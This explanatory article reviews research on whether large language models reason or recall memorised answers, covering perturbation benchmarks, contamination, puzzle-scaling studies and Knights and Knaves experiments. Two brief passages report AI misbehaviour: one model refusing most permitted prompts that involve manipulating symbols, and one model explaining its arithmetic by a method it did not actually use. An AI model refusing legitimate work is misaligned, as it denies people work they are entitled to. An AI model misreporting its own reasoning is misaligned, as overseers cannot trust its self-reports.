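# Does memorisation underpin reasoning in large language models?

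## What memorisation and reasoning mean, and four accounts of how they relate

A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Researchers disagree about what such a model does when it answers a hard question correctly. It may draw on memorisation, which is the storing of something specific to particular training examples, or on reasoning, which is reaching an answer by steps or rules that also work on problems absent from the training data. Researchers also disagree about how the two relate. Some hold that memorised patterns merely pass for reasoning, some that the two are separate abilities, and some that one depends on the other.

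This is hard to settle because models can reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 408. It may have stored the whole equation, which occurs in print. The psychologist Kahneman uses this product as an example in *Of 2 Minds*, an extract from his book on fast and slow thinking. The model may instead have stored only a method, such as adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. It could also combine the two, by estimating that the product is within a few units of 410 and getting the last digit from 7 × 4 = 28, which it has memorised.

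A model's own explanation of how it reached an answer is not much help in finding out what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers looked inside a Claude model while it added 36 and 59. They found neither a memorised addition table nor the method taught in schools. One path computed a rough size for the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude to explain itself, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another method unlike a table, in which three mid-sized models represent numbers as points along a helix and appear to add by manipulating the helix.

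Asking a model many multiplication questions gives better evidence of whether it recalls answers or works them out than asking it one. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model could store all their products. Four-digit numbers form 81 million ordered pairs, so reliable answers to random four-digit products would suggest that the model uses a method, though it might still answer 17 × 24 from memory.

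### How a language model learns

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, a model sees the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), training maximises the sum of log Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁) over every position i in a passage x₀ … xₘ. This means the model is trained to give each token in the text as high a probability as possible, given the tokens before it.

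Training does this by making many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model has no library of documents to consult, so if it can name the capital of Texas unaided, that fact is somewhere in the weights. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts that a user supplies in the prompt.

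The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (12,288 in GPT-3). The embeddings are also learned in training. A stack of layers then revises these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token.

The training objective does not favour rules over recall. Storing "17 × 24 = 408" helps a model predict its training text, and so does learning to multiply. Xiao and Zhu describe a trade-off between storing answers, which uses up weights, and working them out, which uses computation when the model answers. On their view, a model tends to retrieve common facts directly and to need steps for rare problems with several parts.

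Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Tens or hundreds of thousands of examples can be enough, whereas the first phase uses billions or trillions of tokens. For mathematics and programming, many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

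A model can also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, John is twice Mary's age, and Mary will be 10 in 3 years. A model that answers immediately may associate "twice" with "10" and say John is 20, while one that first writes that Mary is now 7 goes on to the correct answer, 14. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a longer chain gives the model more computation. Without a chain, the number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence.

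### Measures of memorisation

In the oldest test of memorisation, researchers give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses this test and treats verbatim recitation as the strongest form of memorisation it measures.

Recitation is an unreliable test of memorisation, because a model can reproduce text it has never seen and may never produce some of the text it has memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data. It did so about 24% as often for comparable passages it had never seen, because some text is predictable. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as memorised only if the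 model gives it a higher probability than matched unseen text would explain. For Llama 3.1 70B and certain books, a 50-token continuation can meet this standard with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, which is far too low for anyone to see the model produce it.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys looser definitions of memorisation. One counts a text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt in Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

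A second measure asks what difference one training example makes. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the formula for it, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023:

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)]

Here A is the training procedure, S is a random portion of the data that contains the example x, S′ is a random portion that lacks it, and L is the trained model's accuracy on x. Suppose models trained on "17 × 24 = 408" get it right 95% of the time and models not trained on it get it right 90% of the time. The score is 0.05, and nearly all of the accuracy comes from something other than training on that example. If the second group's accuracy were only 5%, the score would be 0.90. This measure is the closest of the three to the ordinary meaning of memorising an example. However, it requires training many models, and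 it misses memorisation of text that occurs in thousands of near-copies, because removing one copy leaves the others in place.

Most studies of reasoning use an easier test for memorisation, which is whether a model fails after a small change to the problem, called a perturbation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic. If an edit changes what the question means, a model that relies on memory tends to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons should change its answer. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a model that reasons should still be able to solve the problem, but one that relies on recall may fail. The local inconsistency score used with Knights and Knaves logic puzzles is a measure of this kind.

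The weakness of this definition is that a model can fail on a changed problem for reasons other than memorisation. The new numbers may be harder, or the model may have a general rule that is slightly wrong. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes all three conceptions and adopts this one, under which memorisation and reasoning are opposite ends of a single scale. More of one therefore means less of the other by definition. Under the measure based on removing an example, however, a model can have memorised a problem and also be able to work it out.

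### Definitions of reasoning that decide the dispute in advance

Definitions of reasoning differ even more, and some of them settle whether language models reason before any experiment is run. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, takes reasoning to be thinking in a logical and systematic way. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that maps each stretch of text, up to some maximum length, to a set of probabilities for the next token. Training fits those probabilities to the data without enforcing any rule of logic, so Højer argues that when a model's outputs respect logic, they reflect regularities in the training data. He proposes measuring how closely a model follows a rule by checking whether it gives y a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, whenever y follows from x. But he adds that such measurements would only illustrate how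 stable the kernel is, so even a perfect score would not count as reasoning.

This argument proves less than it seems to. A pocket calculator's program also maps a bounded input to an output, and we could describe it as a Markov kernel whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. That description leaves open whether the program uses a general method for multiplying.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search through intermediate states, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. They define memorisation as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence. Between the two they place "comprehension", learned association that survives rewording. They accept that reasoning could in principle happen inside a model. But they argue that one pass through a fixed stack of layers cannot carry out a search of open-ended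 length, so an answer given without written steps hardly ever counts as reasoning, however general the method that produced it.

Whether a phenomenon called grokking counts as reasoning depends on which definition is used. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. It soon got every training example right but almost every new one wrong. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply to 100%, and later analysis found that the network had learned a general method that uses trigonometric functions. Neither Xiao and Zhu nor Nwadike and colleagues dispute the experiment, but they interpret it differently. Xiao and Zhu present it as reasoning emerging from memorisation, while Nwadike and colleagues class grokking as a special case of comprehension and warn against confusing it with reasoning.

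The definitions above leave open whether memorisation underpins reasoning. Reasoning means using steps or rules that also work on new problems. It may happen in a written chain of thought or within a single forward pass, and it need not resemble human thought. Memorisation means storing what is specific to particular examples, so one model can do both, even on the same problem.

### Answers, facts and procedures

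Much of the remaining confusion arises because people use "memorised" for different kinds of thing. A model can memorise an answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24. It can memorise a fact that helps answer many questions, such as that Dallas is in Texas or that 7 × 4 is 28. It can also store a procedure, such as multiplying by the tens, then by the units, then adding.

A stored answer is useful only for one question and its close paraphrases, whereas a model can combine stored facts to answer other questions. Anthropic found that when Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates "Dallas is in Texas" and then connects this to "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers swapped the internal representation of Texas for that of California, the answer became Sacramento, which would not have happened if Claude had been using a stored answer. Facts also differ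 from recited text. The *FictionalQA* experiments found that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it, so a test for recitation can miss most of what a model knows.

Procedures are hard to classify as either memorisation or reasoning. Kahneman writes that a person faced with 17 × 24 first "retrieved from memory the cognitive program for multiplication" and then carried it out. He offers this as a prototype of slow, deliberate thinking, even though it begins with recall. Someone who calls a model's multiplication "just memorised" because it learned the method from examples would have to say the same of a schoolchild's. A better test is how widely the procedure applies. A method that works for any two numbers is not tied to a particular training example, and running it is reasoning in the sense used here. A solution template that works only for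 problems about apples and prices is much closer to a stored answer. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar point about school mathematics: a model that has seen three such problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory.

### Four accounts

According to the substitution account, memorised patterns take the place of reasoning and only look like it. The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, expresses this view, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is a prominent defender of it. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports his description of language models as "universal approximate retrievers". His group's evidence includes planning puzzles about stacking blocks. Models often solved these in their usual wording, but did drastically worse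 when the researchers replaced the names of the blocks and actions with nonsense words, which left the logic unchanged. The group ran those experiments in 2023 and 2024 on models much weaker than today's. The account predicts that accuracy falls as problems become less familiar, and that a model should do little better than guess when nothing in its training data closely resembles the problem. The other three accounts all allow for success on such problems.

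The separation account treats recall and reasoning as distinct mechanisms in the same model. Hong and colleagues argue that a single direction in a model's internal activity separates questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recall, and that pushing the activity along this direction shifts the model between the two modes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a follow-up, does not dispute that one direction can separate the two kinds of question. However, a difference in activity does not establish that the mechanisms are distinct. The account's main prediction is that it should be possible to disable recall and leave reasoning intact, at least on problems that supply every fact in the prompt, and also to disable reasoning and leave recall intact.

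According to the foundation account, reasoning operates on memorised material or grows out of it. The Dallas example fits the first version. For the second, *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites work by Tänzer and colleagues suggesting that memorisation may be a prerequisite for generalisation (being right on examples outside the training data). Vitaly Feldman has argued on theoretical grounds that a learner must memorise unusual examples to get rare cases right, because real data contain many such cases, some represented by a single example. In grokking, the general method appears after the memorised one, but this order does not establish that one depends on the other. The account's distinctive prediction is that removing or altering stored facts should break or change the new conclusions that rest on them, while recall of other facts should survive damage to reasoning.

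The reverse account holds that memorising or recalling relies on reasoning mechanisms. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two-hop questions, which require joining two facts, such as "who is the crush of Adam's mentor?". Some of the training answers were deliberately wrong. A model could store a wrong answer without working out who the mentor is. Yet when the researchers erased the mentor from the model's internal activity, recall of the wrong answers got worse. Of the four accounts, only this one predicts that disrupting a reasoning step will damage recall even where recall does not need that step.

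Two studies of much larger models extend the idea to ordinary facts, though it is less certain what their results mean. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose chain of thought can be switched on or off, using mostly simple factual questions that need no derivation. With it on, the models reached correct answers that they almost never produced with it off, even over 100 attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts that models had stored but failed to recall directly, compared with 5–15% of facts they had not stored.

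Whether this is reasoning helping memory depends on what the extra text does. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation without any steps of argument. Most of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. In that case recall prompts further recall, which supports the reverse account less strongly than the experiment with the missing mentor does.

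## Familiar problems with the details changed

Most of the evidence for the substitution account comes from perturbation experiments, in which researchers change the details of a problem that models can solve, but not the reasoning it requires, and compare the scores.

Suppose a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls, leaving 12 × 8 − 70 = 26. If the problem is changed to 15 trays, 6 rolls per tray and 50 sales, the steps are the same but the answer is 40. A model that has stored only "26" will fail, but one that has stored a template (multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third) will still succeed. To detect reliance on a template, a researcher can add an irrelevant sentence, such as "3 of the trays are older than the rest." A model that follows the meaning of the problem still answers 40, while one that fits numbers into a familiar pattern may subtract the 3 and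 answer 37.

Even a model that reasons could fail on such versions. It might multiply incorrectly if there were 47 trays of 86 rolls, and the sentence about old trays could mislead it, since school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers.

An early version of the test, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), changed the rules of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. A separate question checked whether the model understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed this check, yet it and the other models did substantially worse under the changed rules, with or without a prompt to work step by step. In most cases they still beat chance. Stored answers to the ordinary tasks would not be enough to explain this, so the models seem to have had some general ability that worked best under the usual rules.

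*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied the test to school mathematics by turning 100 word problems into templates and generating many versions of each with varied names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and much further when the problems included an added clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Several later benchmarks follow this design.

### Whether models give the old answer

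*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tests whether models give the old answer to an altered school mathematics problem when they answer at once, without writing any steps. Recall seems most likely in this setting. The researchers used three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. For each model, they collected the problems it solved this way within ten attempts, then changed one number in each so that the answer should change. In English, the models gave the old answer to 27–32% of the edited problems.

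This overstates how much the models recalled. About 10% of the edits didn't change the correct answer. The models also gave the old answer to 16–25% of the problems when they wrote out their steps, so skipping the steps raised that rate by only 6–12 percentage points.

The other 70% or so is not clear evidence of reasoning either, because the study counted how often the model gave the old answer, not how often it found the new one. A second test is more informative. The researchers reworded the problems but kept the answers the same. Without written steps, the three models got 70%, 86% and 81% of the reworded English problems right. They cannot have been relying on the exact wording, though they might have stored an answer with the gist of a problem.

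Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested whether models still gave the old answers when the details of longer texts were changed. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the structure intact, so events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. For each passage, they made ten invented versions and wrote 12 questions. A model could answer most of the questions from what the passage stated or implied, without knowing anything about the topic.

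All nine models did worse on the invented versions, losing between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points over all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. The losses were larger, between 6.5 and 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage. But when a model got one of these questions wrong, it gave the answer from the real article only 1.0–3.2% of the time.

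The simplest version of the substitution account, in which a model ignores the passage and repeats a stored answer, therefore explains very few of the errors. Recall may still explain part of the gap. A model could answer the real question from memory, or use memory to check its reading, and lose that help when the names are invented. It would then make ordinary mistakes that do not match the old answers.

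Some of the loss may come from reading rather than reasoning, because the models also did worse on questions that only required them to find a statement in the passage. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.8 points on these and 8.0 on the reasoning questions, so unfamiliar content seems to have made the passage harder for this model to use for any purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning but only 3.1 on finding statements, a difference small enough to be chance.

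Tighidet and colleagues also tested passages with only some of the details replaced, which mixed true and false statements about a recognisable subject. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, the fully invented passages would have been the hardest. Stored facts probably interfere when they conflict with the text, disrupting the model's reasoning about the passage rather than replacing it.

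### Whether the altered problem is harder

Computer programs are convenient for this kind of test because running an altered program gives the correct new answer. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 858 questions based on the automatic checks that programmers write for their own software, taken from public Python projects. Each check states what value an expression should have. The researchers hid that value and asked models to predict it, giving them the files that the program uses when it runs. An AI tool then changed only the inputs and ran the program to find the new value.

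All seven models did worse on the new inputs. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69.1% to 65.0% and GPT-4.1-Mini from 66.6% to 58.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models partly rely on memorisation.

But the new questions were probably harder. The tool's task was to design "a more complex test case", including edge cases. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the new input contained invalid attributes, which the model had to detect.

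Another result counts against recall as the main cause. In a separate run, the researchers chose the files by keyword search, so the models often lacked some of the code they needed. DeepSeek-R1 then scored 58.5% on the original questions and 57.2% on the altered ones, and GPT-4.1-Mini scored 54.1% and 51.6%. A model that has memorised an output does not need the right files, so recall should have kept scores on the original questions high. Instead, those scores fell by more than ten points, and most of the gap between the original and altered questions disappeared.

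Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the results of *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which gave models 684 programs with ten altered inputs each. GPT-5.2 predicted 99.12% of the original outputs correctly but did much worse on the altered inputs, scoring −19.52 on the study's measure of the change. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the altered inputs than on the originals, so the altered inputs cannot have been much harder in general. GPT-5.2 may have memorised some of the original questions, which come from a public benchmark, but its drop alone does not establish this.

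Chess offers a way to estimate how familiar a problem is without seeing the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions:

- well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- near-familiar positions, which arise after ten random moves by each side and do not occur in the database;
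- scattered positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

With reasoning at its lowest setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of well-known positions, 8.2% of near-familiar ones and 51.6% of scattered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position, and a player who has learned them should not break them more often in an unfamiliar one.

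That is a good argument, but illegal moves are also easier to make in the random positions, where the player's own king can start in check. Check makes most moves illegal and is uncommon in standard openings. Claude's rate also includes badly written moves, since 14.4% of its answers across all positions were not valid chess notation. The pattern still held when the researchers scored the moves in a second notation.

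The quality of the moves is harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 16 times as much per move in scattered positions as in well-known ones. But the average losses of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games, also varied by a factor of about 14 across the three sets, from 3.91 to 53.73. Much of GPT-5's ratio may therefore be due to some positions being harder, and Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate novelty from difficulty. Still, Leela's results show that good play is possible in all three sets, whereas GPT-5 lost an average of 299 per move in scattered positions even with moderate reasoning.

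More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in well-known positions, 85% in near-familiar ones and 65% in scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues take the smaller relative gain in scattered positions, and the larger number of tokens it took, as signs that a chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation. However, the absolute gain was largest in the scattered positions, where there was least to recall. The Gemini and Claude results come only from the lowest reasoning settings, so they are little evidence of how those models play when they reason at length.

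### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can make recall look like improved reasoning. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards correct answers, but in 2025 researchers reported that models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family also improved on standard mathematics tests when the rewards were random. Models in Meta's Llama family gained little or nothing from the same training.

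In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model wrote the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, these figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, it completed none of the questions and answered 2.0% correctly.

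This is stronger evidence of recall than a drop in scores on altered problems, because a model can rarely work out an answer from only the first half of a question.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in Qwen's training data and repeated the reinforcement learning on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen on MATH-500 by prompting it to retrieve what it had memorised.

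Contamination was probably not the only cause. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the apparent gain to formatting. The untuned Qwen model scored much lower when they put the questions in its official chat format, and training largely brought it back to the level it reached without that format. Long arithmetic expressions also test a narrower skill than MATH-500 does.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a method that rewards answers for their format and length without checking whether they are correct. The method still produced considerable gains on three sets of problems that Wu and colleagues had found to be free of contamination, so a gain without correct rewards is not by itself a sign of memorised answers. This result does not contradict the experiment on arithmetic, because the rewards here are not random.

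Models also do not always do much worse when problems from a leaked test are altered. *Learned or Memorized?* measured how sharply the output of eight code models worsened as small edits to the prompt accumulated. Sensitivity was 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that many researchers suspect is in the training data, compared with 0.5–0.8 on other program-repair tests. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws under similar suspicion. The models may have learned something general from the leaked examples, which is the explanation the paper favours. Sensitivity to small edits may also be a poor measure of memorisation. The paper notes that gaps in a model's knowledge can also cause high sensitivity.

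### Larger versions of familiar puzzles

Researchers can also keep a puzzle's rules and make it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), testing models that write long chains of thought on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method solves every size, but the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

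Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Yet it failed a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11, in which three pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have contained few examples to memorise. This fits the substitution account, but they had no access to the training data to check it.

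Another result fits that account badly. When the prompt included the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. If they had failed because they did not remember the method, the prompt should have helped. They seem instead to have had trouble carrying out a long series of moves without a mistake.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had been given zeros on impossible puzzles. This does not explain their failure with three pairs, which is solvable. But when Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave only solvable versions to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had little trouble with two-person boats. It also reliably solved a version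 with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Puzzles with 100 pairs must be rare in any training data, so rarity cannot be the main source of difficulty, although a model can solve the 100-pair version by repeating a simple pattern.

Lawsen's second objection was that the models had cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short to avoid writing out very long lists. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded, so they could evidently state the method. But this is weak evidence against the substitution account, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

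Solution length is also a poor explanation for failures at eight disks. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided most of that length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

Rare errors could produce such a collapse even in a model that has the right method. If each token is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, a solution of T tokens has no errors with probability pᵀ. With p = 0.999 and T = 2,550, this is about 8%. Lawsen objects that the formula ignores a model's ability to adapt to its own limits. Still, it shows why failure on a long puzzle is weak evidence that the model solved short ones by reciting memorised solutions.

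### How large the drops are

Newer models also lose accuracy when problems change, though sometimes for reasons unrelated to memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, many of which scrambled the text without changing the mathematics. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by far more for models with public weights. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because the model refused to process most prompts that involved manipulating symbols.

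Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the problems when the text followed a winding horizontal path, but only 65% when the same text followed a winding vertical path. Both layouts are unusual, so the difference probably comes from the difficulty of decoding the text.

Even typing errors can lower scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard mistakes reduced GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points when it used a chain of thought, with the largest drops on school word problems. Mistyped words might stop a model from recognising a question it has memorised, but they also make any question harder to understand.

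The size of an edit also matters. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a study that gradually increased one kind of numerical change found performance drops of up to 51.55%, but most benchmarks test only one level of severity. Their averages therefore depend heavily on how large a change the designers chose.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on science tasks that run over several exchanges. Thirteen kinds of change to the tasks lowered average accuracy from 88.67% to 83.18%. The table compares this with the results above.

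| What changed | Model | Original | Altered | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 96% |
| Inputs to a program | DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% | 94% |
| Inputs to a program | GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% | 58.8% | 88% |
| Details of science tasks | Average of eight models | 88.67% | 83.18% | 94% |

The models kept between 88% and 96% of their accuracy on the changed questions. Even if recall of the original questions explained every lost point, it could account for only a small part of what the models get right on these tests.

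The accuracy that models kept when the numbers changed may not all be due to reasoning, since a memorised solution template also works with new numbers. Developers can also train new models on altered problems like those in *GSM-Symbolic*, so a smaller drop in accuracy may only mean that the models have seen similar alterations in training.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to control what a model has seen, as they have done with logic puzzles and path-finding in graphs. *Finding Memo* did this on a small scale with mathematics word problems, fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion weights on questions that either repeated the same names or used a different name each time. Training on varied names raised accuracy on questions with new names by 4.8%, the largest gain in any condition, while training on repeated names barely helped with new ones. The variety of the training examples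 therefore affected how general the learned skill was.

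## Knights and Knaves puzzles: models that memorise and learn to reason at once

Researchers who generate logic puzzles with a computer program can decide exactly which puzzles a model trains on, a control they don't have with published test questions. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024) used such puzzles to measure memorisation and reasoning in the same models during fine-tuning, and found that both increased together.

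### How the puzzle works

The people in a Knights and Knaves puzzle are of two kinds. Everything a knight says is true, and everything a knave says is false. Each person makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is which.

In one of the study's examples, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, which means that the two are of the same kind. If Oliver were a knave, Jacob could not be a knight, because the two would differ and a knight cannot make a false claim. Jacob could not be a knave either, because the two would then be the same and a knave cannot make a true claim. Oliver must therefore be a knight. His statement is then true, so Jacob is a knave, and Jacob's claim is false, as a knave's claim must be.

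Suppose one word changes, so that Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight." Jacob's statement is the same as before, so it still follows that Oliver is a knight. But Oliver's statement now makes Jacob a knight too. The same method now gives a different answer, and a model that had stored the old one would wrongly call Jacob a knave.

The general form is short. Let Bᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. A solution makes this formula true:

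(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⇔ Sₙ)

Each person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible answers, which is 4 for two people and 256 for eight. A program can check them all, and Xie and colleagues kept only puzzles with a single solution. They estimate that about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles exist at their chosen level of complexity, so a newly generated one is very unlikely to be in any training data.

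Their program also produces altered versions of each puzzle. Some alterations change the logic and the answer by replacing one person's whole statement or, as in the example, a single part of it. Others change only the wording, for instance by using unusual names, reordering the statements or calling the two kinds of people angels and devils.

### The memorisation score

The study's measure of memorisation is the local inconsistency score, or LiMem:

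LiMem = accuracy × (1 − CR)

The consistency ratio (CR) is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after an alteration. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 30 of those 80 after they are altered. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its CR is 30/80 = 0.375, so its LiMem is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5, the share of all the puzzles that the model solves only in their original form.

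Neither accuracy nor inconsistency is enough alone to measure memorisation. A model that solves 4 puzzles out of 100, and none of those 4 after alteration, has the highest possible inconsistency, but it can have memorised at most four answers. Its LiMem is 0.04. Another model might solve 90 puzzles and still solve 85 of them after alteration. Its LiMem would be almost the same, at 0.05, but it seems to have a method for solving the puzzles, whereas the first model can hardly solve them. A low LiMem is therefore a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

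A model can also have a high LiMem without having memorised the puzzles. Since altering the logic changes the answer, a model that always called everyone a knight would solve a few of the original puzzles and none of their altered versions. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model that Xie and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, solved 34% of new three-person puzzles and had a LiMem of 0.24 when one statement changed. It can hardly have memorised puzzles that the researchers had just generated. Comparing training puzzles with new ones gives better evidence of memorisation than the score alone.

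### What the models memorised

The puzzles were hard for most models of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79% of two-person puzzles but none with eight people, and GPT-4o's score fell from 68% to 11%. The puzzles are hard partly because a knave's statement can be false in several ways. If Oliver is a knave and says "A and B", only one of the two needs to be false. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024), which introduced an earlier set of these puzzles, reports that the better models struggled mainly to work out what follows from a false statement.

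Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They trained a separate copy for each puzzle size, using 1,000 puzzles for each size from three to eight people and 200 for two people, because fewer two-person puzzles exist. They trained some copies on only the puzzles and answers. They trained others also on a chain of thought, written by the program, that tried out each role and backtracked when it reached a contradiction. Training took five passes through the puzzles for GPT-4o-mini and usually 50 for Llama3-8B.

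GPT-4o-mini came close to 100% accuracy on the three- and five-person puzzles it had trained on. But the models often failed when the researchers altered a training puzzle, and LiMem, a measure of memorisation, reached about 50% on eight-person puzzles. LiMem was generally higher for larger puzzles. It was also higher when the logic changed than when only the wording did, so the models were not simply matching the exact text.

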